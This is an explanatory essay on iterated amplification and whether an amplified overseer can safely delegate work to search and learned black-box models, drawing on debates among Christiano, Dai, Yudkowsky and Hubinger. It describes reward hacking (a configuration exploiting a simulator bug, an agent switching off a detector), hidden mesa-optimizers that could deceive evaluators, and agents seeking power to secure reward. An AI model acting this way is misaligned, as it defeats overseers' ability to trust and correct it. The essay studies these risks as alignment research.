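# Can an amplified overseer safely run search and learned black-box heuristics?

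## What an amplified overseer is and what it would delegate

Iterated amplification is a proposed way of training AI systems for work that no person can judge unaided. A person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the current AI, and combines their answers into an answer to the original question. Developers then train the next AI to give that answer directly, and the person repeats the process with the improved AI on harder questions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method and reports tests of it on small problems.

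They started from the problem that some tasks lack a good training signal. A program can score a game of Go, and people can label photographs or rate a car's driving, but nobody can score economic policy or the security of a large computer network in the same way. There is too much to look at, and learning is very slow when it takes years to see how a policy turned out. Developers often settle for a proxy they can measure. User satisfaction, for instance, may track long-term benefit to society well enough until a system maximizes it. The system may then keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

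An amplified overseer is a person together with all the assistants that person consults. It answers questions and judges work. The dispute is over whether it can also safely run large searches, or train models whose workings nobody understands, and rely on the results.

### One round of the loop

Suppose the question is what the largest risks are in carrying out the design described in a hundred-page document. Call the person H and the current AI X. A round then goes as follows.

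1. H looks at the question, and perhaps at a few pages, and writes a sub-question, say whether the cooling system has a backup.
2. A copy of X answers it. H reads the answer and writes another sub-question, and so on up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the sub-answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train X to produce that final answer from the question alone, with no helpers.

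The first three steps, called amplification, produce a composite system, Amplify(H, X), which is slower than X and, if all goes well, somewhat better. The fourth step, distillation, trains a single fast model to imitate the composite. To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how H chooses sub-questions and combines answers, and they use it to generate most of the training data.

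At first X answers at random, so H ignores it and answers whatever questions a person can answer alone. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into pieces X can answer, and X learns to copy the combined answers too. The process never uses an outside score. How H chooses to combine the pieces implicitly defines a good answer, and that choice usually involves value judgments as well as facts.

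Training teaches X to match the answers without retaining the tree of sub-questions that produced them. X may reach those answers by its own rules, which treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this flexibility important because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than considering it whole. The same flexibility means that even the simplest version of the scheme includes opaque learned models, since every assistant the overseer consults is one.

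Their experiments used five algorithmic puzzles. In one of them, X sees a shuffling rule for 64 items and must say where an item lands after the rule is applied up to 64 times. This question is easy to split because applying the rule 64 times is the same as applying it 32 times and then 32 more. X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. Amplification took less expert effort, since it needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples. But a hand-written program did the splitting, in domains chosen because a program could. The tests are good evidence that the loop can run stably without an outside score, but Christiano and colleagues say they don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

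The forum post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* explains that the same cycle drives AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. The program learns one function that proposes moves and another that estimates who will win. It uses both to guide 1,600 steps of tree search before each move, and training then teaches the first function to predict what the search will choose. Better proposals improve the search, which in turn produces better training data. Search fills the role that a person has in iterated amplification. This works in Go because the rules determine who won. OpenAI wrote in its account of iterated amplification that training like AlphaGo Zero's reinforces a signal that already exists, whereas amplification has to build one up. Letting the overseer run searches would bring AlphaGo Zero's method of amplification into a scheme designed for tasks that have no such built-in way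 to score results.

### HCH, and why people expected it to be safe

If the loop ran forever with perfect training, it would settle on an ideal that Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The definition is recursive: HCH answers a question the way H would answer it if H could put further questions to HCH. In the notation above,

HCH = Amplify(H, HCH).

Unrolled, this is a tree of people, each able to consult further copies of the same arrangement. If everyone asks five sub-questions, a tree with ten levels below the top contains 1 + 5 + 5² + … + 5¹⁰, or about 12 million, people. Eleven flawless rounds of training would in principle be enough to imitate them. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, adds that reaching HCH exactly would take unlimited data, an infinitely large model and endless training time, so HCH serves as a way to think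 about the scheme's goal.

The hope is that this tree is safe because every node is a person doing something a person would endorse, such as asking a sensible question, reading an answer, or drawing a conclusion. Hubinger argues that if the people in the tree do all the optimization, and developers control what those people do, then no part of the system should be optimizing for goals that nobody chose. He grants that people in the tree could still carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose.

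Some input, perhaps a misleading philosophical argument or a form of blackmail, might cause such an accident by corrupting the person who reads it, and the corrupted copy could pass it on to others. Because of this risk, the forum essay *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes two designs for the overseer. The high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day to study any input. The low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a set small enough for developers to verify that none of them works as an attack. The essay reports Christiano's guess that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably would not. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives about 10⁸ two-word phrases.

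That protection reduces the overseer's performance. A good translator who reads a whole sentence draws on knowledge she could never write down, and she can't use that knowledge if she sees only two words at a time. A low-bandwidth overseer has to reason explicitly, in small pieces, and according to the essay it would do some tasks worse than an ordinary person. One way to recover the lost performance, also mentioned in the essay, is to search over a space of solutions. Restricting the overseer more tightly for safety therefore increases the incentive to delegate part of the work to a search.

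### Competitiveness

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, something measures the result, and training makes the actions that led to good results more likely, whether or not anyone knows why they worked. A strategy found this way may exist only as a pattern across many numerical weights, and there may be no chain of sub-questions that leads to it. An overseer that accepts only steps a person can follow could therefore miss strategies that a less careful developer gets with almost no extra effort.

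This matters because a safe method should be competitive, meaning that it performs about as well as the unsafe alternative and takes about the same resources. If it falls far short, people who want results will use the alternative. Hubinger distinguishes training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training process without losing that lead, from performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system can do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. He notes that a proposal to do nothing would be quite safe but useless. Whether amplification is performance competitive depends on what HCH can do, and Hubinger suggests it would fail if hard problems require flashes of intuition that no tree of people can reproduce.

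*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* claims only that the approach produces an agent as capable as some known unaligned learning algorithm. It does not claim that the agent will outperform unaligned rivals, or that it will never misread its instructions or take a catastrophic action. Even so, the target is demanding when the algorithm to match is reinforcement learning, because the overseer must find any trick the unaligned system happens to find, or something as good.

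### Four kinds of delegation

Suppose someone asks the amplified overseer to keep a large computer network secure. It could break the whole task into sub-questions and reason through them, or it could delegate parts of the task to subroutines. A subroutine here is any search, trained model or fixed rule that the overseer runs as part of its own reasoning.

The overseer could delegate a search to a program that generates ten thousand firewall configurations, runs each one against simulated attacks, and keeps the one that lets the fewest through. The simulation is the evaluator, the procedure that scores candidates. The process doesn't record why the chosen configuration did best. AlphaGo Zero's tree search is another example, and its evaluator is an estimate of who will win.

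The overseer could train a predictor on measured data. For example, it could collect several years of traffic logs, mark which connections came shortly before a break-in, and fit a model that flags dangerous connections today. The model learns from these data, and the overseer doesn't need to know which features of the traffic the model relies on.

The overseer could train an agent by reinforcement learning. The agent runs a copy of the network, changes its settings, and earns a reward for each day the detectors report no intrusion. Unlike a firewall configuration, which stays fixed once installed, the agent keeps making choices, including in situations its training never covered.

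Or the overseer could adopt a rule based only on its record. Suppose the network's staff have for years usually restarted a certain server on Tuesday nights, and break-ins are rarer in the weeks when they remember to, but nobody has found out why. A rule like this is the simplest kind of black-box heuristic. Using it requires no new training or search, but the overseer must be willing to act on a regularity it cannot explain.

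### Two dangers

A winning firewall configuration might stop the simulated attacks by triggering a bug in the simulator. The agent might discover that switching off a detector produces the same reward as stopping an intruder. In both cases the evaluator gives a high score to a result that doesn't do the intended job, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking requires only a flaw in the scoring and enough attempts, so it can happen even when the candidate is a list of firewall settings, with no intelligence or aims. If one configuration in ten thousand exploits the flaw and outscores all those that don't, a random search of a hundred candidates has about a 1 per cent chance of finding such a configuration, and a search of ten thousand has about a 63 per cent chance.

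The other danger remains even when the evaluator is perfect. Suppose that during training, the network was nearly always safe on days when traffic was low. Training might then produce an agent that tries to keep traffic low, which earns a perfect score as long as low traffic and safety coincide. On a busy network, that agent would skilfully cut off legitimate users. The literature calls an optimizer with an aim its developers never gave it an optimization daemon or mesa-optimizer, and people disagree about how readily search and training produce one. A comment on *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* gives the example of evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness and produced humans, who want many other things.

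Hubinger makes the same distinction, using the terms outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is about whether we would like a system that really pursued the training objective, and inner alignment is about whether training produces a system that pursues it. A better evaluator helps against a configuration that exploits the simulator, but does little about an agent that behaves faultlessly on every test it faces. Ruling out hidden optimizers, in turn, would not fix the buggy simulator. The two problems can also combine if an agent with its own aims understands the evaluator well enough to deceive it deliberately. The Tuesday restart seems to me the mildest case on the list because a rule that simple can't have aims, though its good record could still be a coincidence.

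### The question and the four positions

Amplification looked safe because people would endorse each step of the reasoning. But some useful strategies don't consist of steps that anyone can endorse, so amplification may fall behind reinforcement learning. Search and trained models could help it keep up, but they would choose results by their scores, with no one following the reasons. Can an amplified overseer use these tools in its own reasoning while the whole system remains as trustworthy as the people in the tree?

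Some argue that the overseer should openly delegate to searches and trained models, using whatever transparency and robustness checks it has, because a competitive system will need opaque heuristics somewhere. Critics reply that this brings back the unsupervised optimization that amplification was supposed to replace. Others would limit the AI to imitating the overseer and accept any resulting loss of capability. A third group would allow delegation only under informed oversight, which requires the overseer to have all the information the subroutine has about whether its output is good.

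## The case for letting the overseer commission search and trained models

The case for delegation begins with a limit on what amplification can teach. After each round of training, the new model must be able to answer the sub-questions needed for the next round, as well as the questions people care about. The full tree of sub-questions can be extremely large without causing a problem, because nobody ever runs all of it at once. But if the pieces are much harder to learn than the whole task, the model never masters them and training stops making progress. A developer who trains a model directly on the whole task avoids this problem.

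Christiano stated this constraint in the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), a forum post by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had raised many doubts about the scheme. The two had already discussed the problem using the example of translation. A translation program learns from pairs of sentences and needs no theory of grammar. An amplified overseer would ask what each phrase might mean and how the meanings combine, so its assistants would have to learn a good deal of linguistics. Dai pointed out that machine learning could already produce a translator but, as far as he knew, not a linguist.

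### The molecule

Dai then offered a cleaner case, in which someone asks the overseer for a property of a molecule, such as the energy needed to break a certain bond. If the overseer knows quantum mechanics, it can work out the answer through sub-questions that amount to a simulation of the electrons. An exact calculation must include every way of placing the electrons in the available orbitals, and for water, with ten electrons and fifty orbitals, there are about 4.5 trillion ways. If the overseer doesn't know quantum mechanics, it must first discover it, so its assistants must learn to do science.

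A chemist with a table of measured molecules can fit a model that predicts a property directly from a molecule's structure. The model might learn that a certain group of atoms usually weakens the bond next to it, and predict well without representing electrons at all. Dai concluded that the overseer can't always write out a worked solution for the AI to learn from. In such cases, developers could supervise only the answer.

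The example assumes that somebody has measured enough molecules, and that the molecules in question resemble the measured ones. Recent chemistry supports the part of the example in which a learned shortcut replaces explicit physics. Li and Chan (2025), in *Predictive Free Energy Simulations Through Hierarchical Distillation of Quantum Hamiltonians*, describe accurate quantum methods as computationally prohibitive for the free energies of reactions in liquids and other condensed matter, so they train a model on a small number of compute-intensive calculations. Their training data come from quantum calculations, whereas Dai imagined measurements. An overseer could do the same by running standard chemistry software on a few molecules, which would also be delegation, but to a program whose steps follow known physics.

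Christiano replied that the overseer only has to match what a reinforcement learning agent can do, and that agent doesn't do quantum mechanics or simulate electrons. It has found some structure in the data that makes prediction possible, and the overseer has to find the same structure. A tree of unlimited size would solve the problem by brute simulation, but with a round of training after each step, the simulating branches would get stuck because no model could learn them. The structure that remains may be opaque, in which case developers would need an argument that it is safe to use a heuristic that has no internal structure and just happens to work.

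He gave his own example of knowledge that nobody can reach by reasoning alone. If a random circuit of twenty logic gates is hidden in a black box, someone watching which inputs give which outputs will at some point have to guess at circuits and check them, however clever their approach to alignment. Christiano had earlier called searching for trees of reasoning that do well empirically "scary business", since this brings back the ordinary problems of machine learning. When Dai asked whether he meant that the overseer should avoid such searches, he answered that some trial and error is necessary and that people should be careful with it and keep it to a minimum.

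Acting on an unexplained pattern can also be well-intentioned. Christiano compared the AI to a human assistant who wants to help, notices that one thing tends to follow another, and isn't clever enough to find out why. The assistant will sometimes act on the pattern, cautiously, and will sometimes be wrong. Christiano was happy to call an AI that does the same aligned, but he added that good outcomes require a further assumption about what the AI can notice. The comparison fails if one part of the system understands the pattern but the part making the decision doesn't.

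His standard for an understandable model of the world allows for this. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* describes a "comprehensible" model as one that is good because of optimization that people supplied and therefore understand. Such a model can still contain entries of the form "when X happens, Y seems to happen after".

### Training the models openly

If opaque regularities have to enter somewhere, Dai asked, why hunt for them through a tree of sub-questions? He suggested that the overseer train separate, auxiliary models at each round. For the molecule, a round would go like this:

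1. The overseer gathers whatever data it can get, here measurements of molecules.
2. It trains a model to predict the property from the structure.
3. It examines the model with whatever transparency and robustness methods it wants to use.
4. In the next round the overseer can consult the model as a tool.

Dai found it inelegant to worry about the safety of opaque structures inside the tree and then again in distillation. His proposal also has a practical advantage, because a separate predictor has a known purpose and known training data. The overseer can test it on molecules it has never seen, refuse to use it for unfamiliar ones, and discard it if it fails. If the general-purpose assistant learns the same regularity instead, people may not know which answers depend on it.

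For this to work, the data must measure what the overseer cares about. Bond energies easily meet this requirement, because a laboratory can measure them and a molecule contains no agent that benefits from a wrong prediction. Trustworthy measurements of whether a policy is good for people are much harder to find. The checks in the third step must also catch whatever might be wrong with the model, and Dai's proposal doesn't specify them.

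Christiano gave a qualified yes. He agreed that the final scheme probably wouldn't do this work in two places and said it could end up looking the way Dai described, though he thought there were more natural ways to combine the parts. But he said amplification would probably have to replicate or verify all or most of the trained model's implicit thinking so that the overseer could judge its output properly. Some heuristics would "just work", whether discovered by machine learning or by the overseer's own trial and error, and someone would still have to confirm that those were safe.

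This condition removes much of the proposal's apparent benefit. The overseer wanted a trained model because it couldn't do the reasoning itself, and now it has to check that reasoning. Christiano saw a possible solution in distinguishing bare regularities from heuristics that plan. In his view, the main danger is a heuristic that chooses actions for their consequences, and such a heuristic must have internal structure that the overseer could look for. A heuristic without structure would have no plan to conceal, so the molecular predictor could be accepted on those grounds even if nobody ever learned why it works. But the overseer would need to distinguish a heuristic without structure from one whose structure it has failed to see.

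### Who should run the search

A related dispute about search began with the training step. Developers can train the fast model to imitate the amplified overseer, or use reinforcement learning with the overseer's ratings as the reward. Reinforcement learning is itself a search, and it may find an output that gets a high rating by exploiting a weakness in the overseer. Imitation seems to avoid this.

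Christiano doubted that it would be enough. Let Q(a) be the system's estimate of how good an action a is. A simple and powerful way to act is to generate many candidates and take the one with the highest score:

a* = the candidate among a₁, …, a_N for which Q(a) is largest.

He argued that a competitive system needs to be able to do this at run time, after training. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, still searches before each move. If some action triggers a flaw in Q, a search at run time can find that action just as a search during training can. Banning search in training would therefore only move the problem to run time, and developers have to make Q secure either way. He added that amplification optimizes even without an explicit search, because everyone in the tree chooses among options and the tree compounds their choices.

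The argument depends on the system needing to be competitive. It won't persuade someone who would accept a weaker system, or who can show that a milder way of choosing performs almost as well.

The reply to Christiano was that it matters a great deal who runs the search. At run time, the overseer runs it, or a model trained to act as the overseer would, and the overseer has more information about the situation that calls for a search. It can decide how many candidates to test and avoid generating ones likely to trigger a flaw in Q. The search inside reinforcement learning is dumb by comparison, because the designer has to choose its safeguards ahead of time and apply the same ones to every situation.

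If an overseer searching for a firewall configuration knows that its simulator handles malformed packets badly, it can exclude every configuration whose success depends on such packets and search the rest as widely as it likes. Testing fewer candidates would also reduce the danger, but it would lower the chance of finding a good configuration. If the simulator is new and its faults are unknown, the overseer can keep the search small until it has studied a few winning configurations. A fixed rule written before training would have to be strict enough for the new simulator, so it would waste effort on the familiar one.

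The overseer also controls what the search is for. In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano used the example of making toast to explain corrigibility, which roughly means being helpful to the user while keeping the user in control. The overseer should never ask only for the fastest way to make the user some toast. It might ask for the fastest way along with its possible pros and cons, and it should work these out while it devises the method. A search for speed alone would return a finished plan and leave any harm in it for a later check to catch. Christiano expected this care to require a larger tree for the same performance, but he hoped the trained model would need little extra computation.

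A commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critical essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), liked guided search for a similar reason. Safety checks can run during the search, which makes it less likely to evaluate dangerous solutions at all.

All this helps only with flaws that the overseer knows about or can guess at. The overseer can avoid the packet bug because somebody noticed it, but a wide search may well find a fault that nobody suspected. The model that learns to act as the overseer must also learn the overseer's caution, not just its skill at finding high scores.

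Christiano hoped to deal with the overseer's weaknesses mainly through security amplification, which splits the work among low-bandwidth overseers. The other participant in the exchange had assumed a design like this from the start and was still worried, because breaking a task into parts is like programming, and people make mistakes when they program. Even if no single person in the tree can be fooled, the tree might still combine their answers in a way that a clever candidate exploits.

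### Insight as guessing and checking

Search might also supply the kind of insight that step-by-step reasoning seems to lack. A scientist with a week can absorb a whole problem and then suddenly see the answer. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay doubted that ten million scientists working for ten minutes each could match one working for a week. He thought they could do so only by acting as "human transistors", each carrying out a tiny step of a program that none of them understood.

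Christiano responded that a brute-force search can simulate a stroke of insight. The overseer samples many proposals of the kind a person might make, evaluates each one, and keeps the best. If one proposal in ten thousand contains the needed idea, thirty thousand random proposals have about a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. The overseer only has to recognize the idea, so nobody has to explain where it came from.

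He acknowledged that this introduces a powerful optimization, which may find an attack on the process that evaluates the proposals. The problem changes from finding a good solution to securely judging whether a solution is good, and the judging has to be very reliable. Suppose one proposal in ten thousand is good. If the evaluator accepts every good proposal but also one in ten thousand of the bad ones, about half of what it accepts will be bad. For 99 per cent of the accepted proposals to be good, it can accept only about one in a million of the bad ones.

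Christiano thought this might be achievable because the evaluator can be much larger than the search. A person may produce a proposal in a minute, and the overseer can then ask thousands of sub-questions to look for ways it could fail. A critic objected that brute force gives up on competing on speed. Christiano answered that the amplified process was never meant to be fast. During training, only a few nodes of the tree run at a time, and the trained model supplies the other answers. The size of the tree mostly affects how many rounds of training are needed. When the same critic asked how the evaluators could be sure to cover the whole space of solutions, Christiano said they could pick candidates at random.

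Christiano extended the argument to hypotheses that people cannot break into parts. Suppose the overseer adopts a theory only because its calculations predict well, and the theory is an optimization daemon. To do harm, the daemon must think about how to subvert the system. If the overseer can break the job of understanding those thoughts into parts, it can inspect the hypothesis and reject it. That inspection may also require searches, but only the kinds that the daemon itself uses to make sense of the world. He expected these to be easier than the search that produced the daemon, so each check would rest on easier ones and the argument would not be circular.

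The reduction requires that good ideas turn up often enough among the samples, that people can recognize an idea they could not have produced, and that evaluation can itself be split into small pieces. Christiano called the last of these the most interesting question for security, especially for a low-bandwidth overseer. Experiments are needed to show how well real evaluators hold up under a strong search.

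Even if all of this holds, the argument works better for some kinds of delegation than for others. An overseer can check a proof line by line or look for ways a firewall design might fail. But when the only evidence for a molecular predictor is its track record, the overseer has no such steps to check and can do little more than test its predictions against measurements of more molecules.

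## The case that delegation brings back unsupervised optimization

An overseer that relies on a search has to trust a result whose reasons nobody followed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suspects that amplification has this problem even without an added search. His essay *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* starts from a point he expected Christiano to accept, that a system built from aligned parts isn't necessarily aligned.

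### A bureaucracy that nobody understands

Yudkowsky asked Christiano what the tree of people would look like if someone ran it in full, without training a model to replace most of it. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass each other phone numbers without knowing the overall plan. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room produces fluent Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. If the room ordered a meal, the choice of dish wouldn't depend on what the person inside likes to eat.

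In the same way, the people in the tree might be kind and careful while they carry out a program that none of them understands. Yudkowsky's example was Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without writing out every second derivative. Workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the end of it, could get a rough idea of a second derivative from acceleration, but no everyday comparison would let them use Hessian-free optimization in a design. If the tree invents the method anyway, Yudkowsky suspects that the workers are in effect running the code of a general AI. Letting them break the rules now and then wouldn't help them steer it, because they can't tell whether the method is serving a good or bad purpose.

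This defeats any argument that a tree must be good because the people in it are good, but it doesn't show that every large tree runs a program its members can't follow. One commenter on the essay argued that companies do things no employee could do alone, yet are usually only moderately misaligned because their executives have a fairly good idea of the whole plan. But that is reassuring only if somebody near the top can understand a summary of the work, and Yudkowsky chose his example to cast doubt on that.

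Christiano replied that misalignment results from "specific optimization pressures", and that a system without them has no particular reason to become misaligned. He said he had never argued that aligned parts make an aligned whole. His plan is to build weak agents that do no problematic optimization internally, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that aligned people can still carry out unaligned optimization, "and then we're back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was over whether difficult thinking can be split into pieces, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

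In the comments, one of the scheme's researchers predicted that people could probably learn to break up a task like inventing Hessian-free optimization without acting as mere transistors, and expected good demonstrations within one or two years. When asked about these two years later, the researcher reported reasonable progress on easier problems, including some in physics, but said it was much slower than hoped.

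### What grows inside the box

Yudkowsky and Christiano had already argued about learned models on Facebook in 2017. In what he called an oversimplified account of their disagreement, Yudkowsky wrote that Christiano treats "learn this function" as a basic operation that machine learning performs better and better and can probably perform faithfully. On this view, the remaining work is to combine such operations into something aligned. Yudkowsky himself thinks that whatever is inside a large enough black box will kill the people who use it.

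He starts from how evolution produced humans with aims of their own. A training process that can learn to predict complicated human judgments must be able to choose among hypotheses as large as a human mind, so the one it selects may be as intelligent as a human. If so, the first basic operation is already dangerous, and developers never get as far as composing such operations.

Christiano called this mostly correct and agreed that it would be dangerous if people had to deal directly with an arbitrarily large black box. But he expects that before anyone builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, developers can build one with an IQ of 199 that can help oversee the next, so alignment only has to be preserved through each small step. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky would doubt the IQ-199 system too, since even a dull aligned AI might need a learner powerful enough to contain a hidden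 optimizer. Christiano answered that the first step uses AI much like what already existed, so anyone who objects to it should be able to name something that existing systems can't do.

The argument from small steps works if the overseer knows nearly as much as the system it is judging, but delegation can break that condition. An overseer trains a separate predictor for the questions its own reasoning can't answer. A predictor of molecular properties may learn regularities that no assistant from an earlier round learned, so the gap in knowledge can be wide even when the gap in general intelligence is narrow.

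### Adding a search on purpose

Yudkowsky doubted that AlphaGo's success carries over to amplification, because amplification has no equivalent of the rules of Go to determine who won. In his example, a network's moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer, and developers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 steps and continue from there. If the first network's judgment stops improving, there is no external check on whether the second is playing better or worse. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He thinks that is enough, since people would eventually reach good answers.

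A delegated search optimizes for whatever its evaluator rewards, which brings back an outside target. Yudkowsky calls the resulting difficulty the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose someone wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily run each candidate, check that it solves the cube and count the moves. But the winning program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile-phone signals. The score measures only how well a program solves cubes, while the user wants a program optimized for solving cubes and nothing else. A careless team can use the easy test and start training. Yudkowsky guessed that difficulties of this general kind could delay a careful team by two years.

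In Christiano's slightly different description of the problem, reinforcement learning optimizes only for X but is liable to produce an agent that optimizes for Y. He hoped to address this by giving a smarter overseer insight into the agent's thinking and by finding situations where the agent is especially likely to behave badly. He considered both hard, and said that a proof that either was impossible would largely convince him that his approach was doomed.

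The optimization discussed so far comes from training, but it could also arise in the tree itself. Yudkowsky imagined a tree so large that it effectively runs a genetic algorithm, breeding candidates and keeping those that win the most approval from the people inside the tree. He expected the algorithm to find ways of hacking those people, who "are not secure systems". Christiano's remark about square one was his answer to this example. An overseer that deliberately searches for whatever its assistants will approve of sets up much the same process.

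The second step of Christiano's plan, adding capability without problematic optimization, now depends on showing that this particular search is harmless. His remark that such searches are "scary business" suggests that this would be hard. In a later discussion of informed oversight, someone defending the scheme similarly conceded that an overseer who makes a sophisticated decision normally knows why it works, except when the overseer got lucky or ran a very powerful search.

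Christiano admits the problem most directly in the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. A critic accused him of claiming to have removed all pressure towards misalignment. He answered that removing it was the goal, and listed three pressures that worried him. First, harmful goal-directed reasoning might sometimes arise in one of the people. Second, some patterns of thought might spread through the tree just because they are good at spreading. Third, people in the tree might deliberately run optimization to stay competitive, without being able to align it. Delegated search is an example of the third. Christiano believed there were plausible approaches to all three, but he didn't claim to have finished any of them.

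A small risk in each round of delegation adds up over many rounds. If each round had an independent 5 per cent chance of letting a harmful optimizer through, the chance of at least one getting through in eleven rounds would be about 43 per cent. The rounds probably aren't independent, because each one trains the assistants that check the next, so an early failure could weaken every later check.

The objection is weak against a subroutine that searches over firewall settings, and much stronger against one that searches over programs, plans or trained agents and evaluates them by a person's approval.

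### Who aligns the combination?

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued the point about composition with a game-playing example. Each person in the tree handles one board position, sends messages about possible next moves to the people below, and returns a verdict to the person above. If everyone does this faithfully, the result depends on whether tree search was the right method and whether the rule for scoring final positions is good, not on the people's values. The commenter complained that amplification just moves the problem to the strategy for combining many small computations, and "that problem seems just as hard as the regular alignment problem".

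A more sympathetic reader understood the scheme in nearly the same way. In this reader's view, having aligned individuals ensures only that none of them tries to sabotage the work. Everything else comes from thinking carefully beforehand about how they should act, after which a lookup table could in principle replace them.

The critic also doubted that the work could be split into small pieces. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, is easy to hand over because a single table of numbers contains everything the next worker needs. But people understand such procedures well, so hidden optimizers are hardly a worry there. In creative science, a newcomer might need a whole week to absorb what others had found, and run out of time before adding anything. A game-playing program might improve its intuition in one branch of a search and use it in another, which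 requires a link between branches that the tree doesn't have.

Christiano replied that the tree can spread knowledge over many people, each holding a part. A branch that needs something from another branch can rerun it as a sub-question. This would be absurdly wasteful in a real organization, but training never runs more than a few nodes at a time. He also argued that people can distribute anything they can formalize, because a formal statement divides easily into parts. Intuition would then just be a faster way to reach the conclusions of formal reasoning.

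This is a fair answer to the doubt about small pieces, at least for knowledge that someone can formalize. It doesn't address the complaint that choosing the strategy is itself the alignment problem. Christiano's reduction of search to evaluation implies that when the chosen strategy is a search, safety depends almost entirely on the evaluator.

### A perfect search box

A year later Christiano posed the problem in a much simpler form. Writing under his forum name, paulfchristiano (2019), in *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, imagined a magic box called Opt. Its input is a program U that gives a score to any string x of n bits, and its output is the string with the highest score:

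Opt(U) = the x for which U(x) is largest.

Opt takes only n times as much computation as scoring one n-bit string, while brute force would have to score all 2ⁿ strings. For 100-bit strings, that means 100 evaluations instead of about 10³⁰. Since a string can encode a program, Opt can also search for programs, which makes it a rough stand-in for machine learning.

Someone who doesn't care about safety can build a capable agent with two uses of Opt:

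1. Collect data from many sensors, including one that reports a reward.
2. Use Opt to find a program M that predicts these data well.
3. Use Opt again to find a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward when it interacts with M.

If the agent plans far ahead and its reward is hard to influence, it may skilfully acquire power to get the reward. Christiano wanted an aligned agent that is just as good at acquiring influence but uses it to give people security and time to reflect, and keeps following their instructions. It should also need almost no extra resources. He would accept a constant-factor increase at worst, but ideally the percentage increase would shrink towards zero as models become more complex.

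Iterated amplification doesn't fit this budget, because every round trains a new agent and so needs another call to Opt. When Wei Dai asked, Christiano confirmed that this was why a sequence of agents is a problem. He saw one possible exception. If each agent is twice as large as its overseer, the total is n + n/2 + n/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2n. But he thought a solution would more likely avoid amplification altogether.

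Could developers put all the safety requirements into one score instead? Let S(π, x) measure how safely policy π behaves on input x. For a given policy, Opt can find the input on which it behaves worst. A developer who wants the policy with the best worst case has to solve

max over π of [ min over x of S(π, x) ].

U would have to search every input to score even one policy. It could do that efficiently only by calling Opt, but a program passed to Opt can't call Opt itself. A commenter named Buck explained this limit and noted that Opt still allows a weaker guarantee. Developers can find a policy, search for an input on which it behaves badly, and refuse to run it if they find one. In the worst case the system does nothing, which is safe but not competitive with the unaligned agent. Developers could add the bad input to the score and try again, but each attempt takes more calls to Opt.

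Christiano preferred to look for a second policy, π⁺, that answers questions using everything π knows. People could ask π⁺ for the best thing to do, and it would know as much about acquiring influence as π does. This requires designing a score that rewards good answers and showing that a suitable π⁺ needs to be only slightly more complicated than π. He admitted that "everything π knows" was imprecise, but he roughly meant what an ideal reasoner would believe after learning that π earns a high reward.

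A commenter named Ofer objected that any program Opt returns might contain an optimizer with its own aims. Christiano replied that if developers can test whether a model behaves badly on a given input, they can use Opt to search for such inputs and catch any model that would misbehave. Ofer doubted that anyone could write the test. Christiano said he hoped it was possible, and that he expected to get most of the test from Opt too. Developers would therefore need an evaluator they can trust even if the search were perfect.

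The toy model doesn't prove that safe delegation is impossible. Christiano wanted either a method that works or a clear argument that none can, and Dai warned that there might be neither. Cryptographers similarly trust a cipher mostly because many capable people have tried and failed to break it. Even if Opt took the full 2ⁿ time, making the unaligned agent impractically slow, Christiano didn't think it would be trivial to build an aligned agent that keeps up with the unaligned one.

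Real training also differs from Opt in that it improves a model through many small changes, and the current model can help judge the next one. Christiano thought a single change was so similar to generating options and picking the best that it would be surprising if developers could align one and not the other. But he thought a long sequence of changes might make the problem easier. If so, the overseer has a reason to prefer subroutines that improve gradually under its supervision, because a single large search returns only the best option it found, with no slightly weaker version to help the overseer judge it.

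## The case for using imitation only, and what it costs

An overseer can avoid having to trust a search by not running one. Developers train the fast model to copy what the amplified overseer would say, and the people in the tree reason their way to answers instead of searching for the highest-scoring one. Hubinger calls this imitative amplification. He prefers it to approval-based amplification, which trains the model to give the answer that a person consulting that model would most approve of. Christiano usually has reinforcement learning on approval in mind when he describes amplification.

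### Knowing where training leads

Hubinger's preference comes from a test he calls outer alignment at optimum. A loss function L gives each model M a number measuring how badly it does on the training objective. Let l* be the lowest loss any model can reach. The loss function passes the test if

every model M* with L(M*) = l* is at least trying to do what its developers want.

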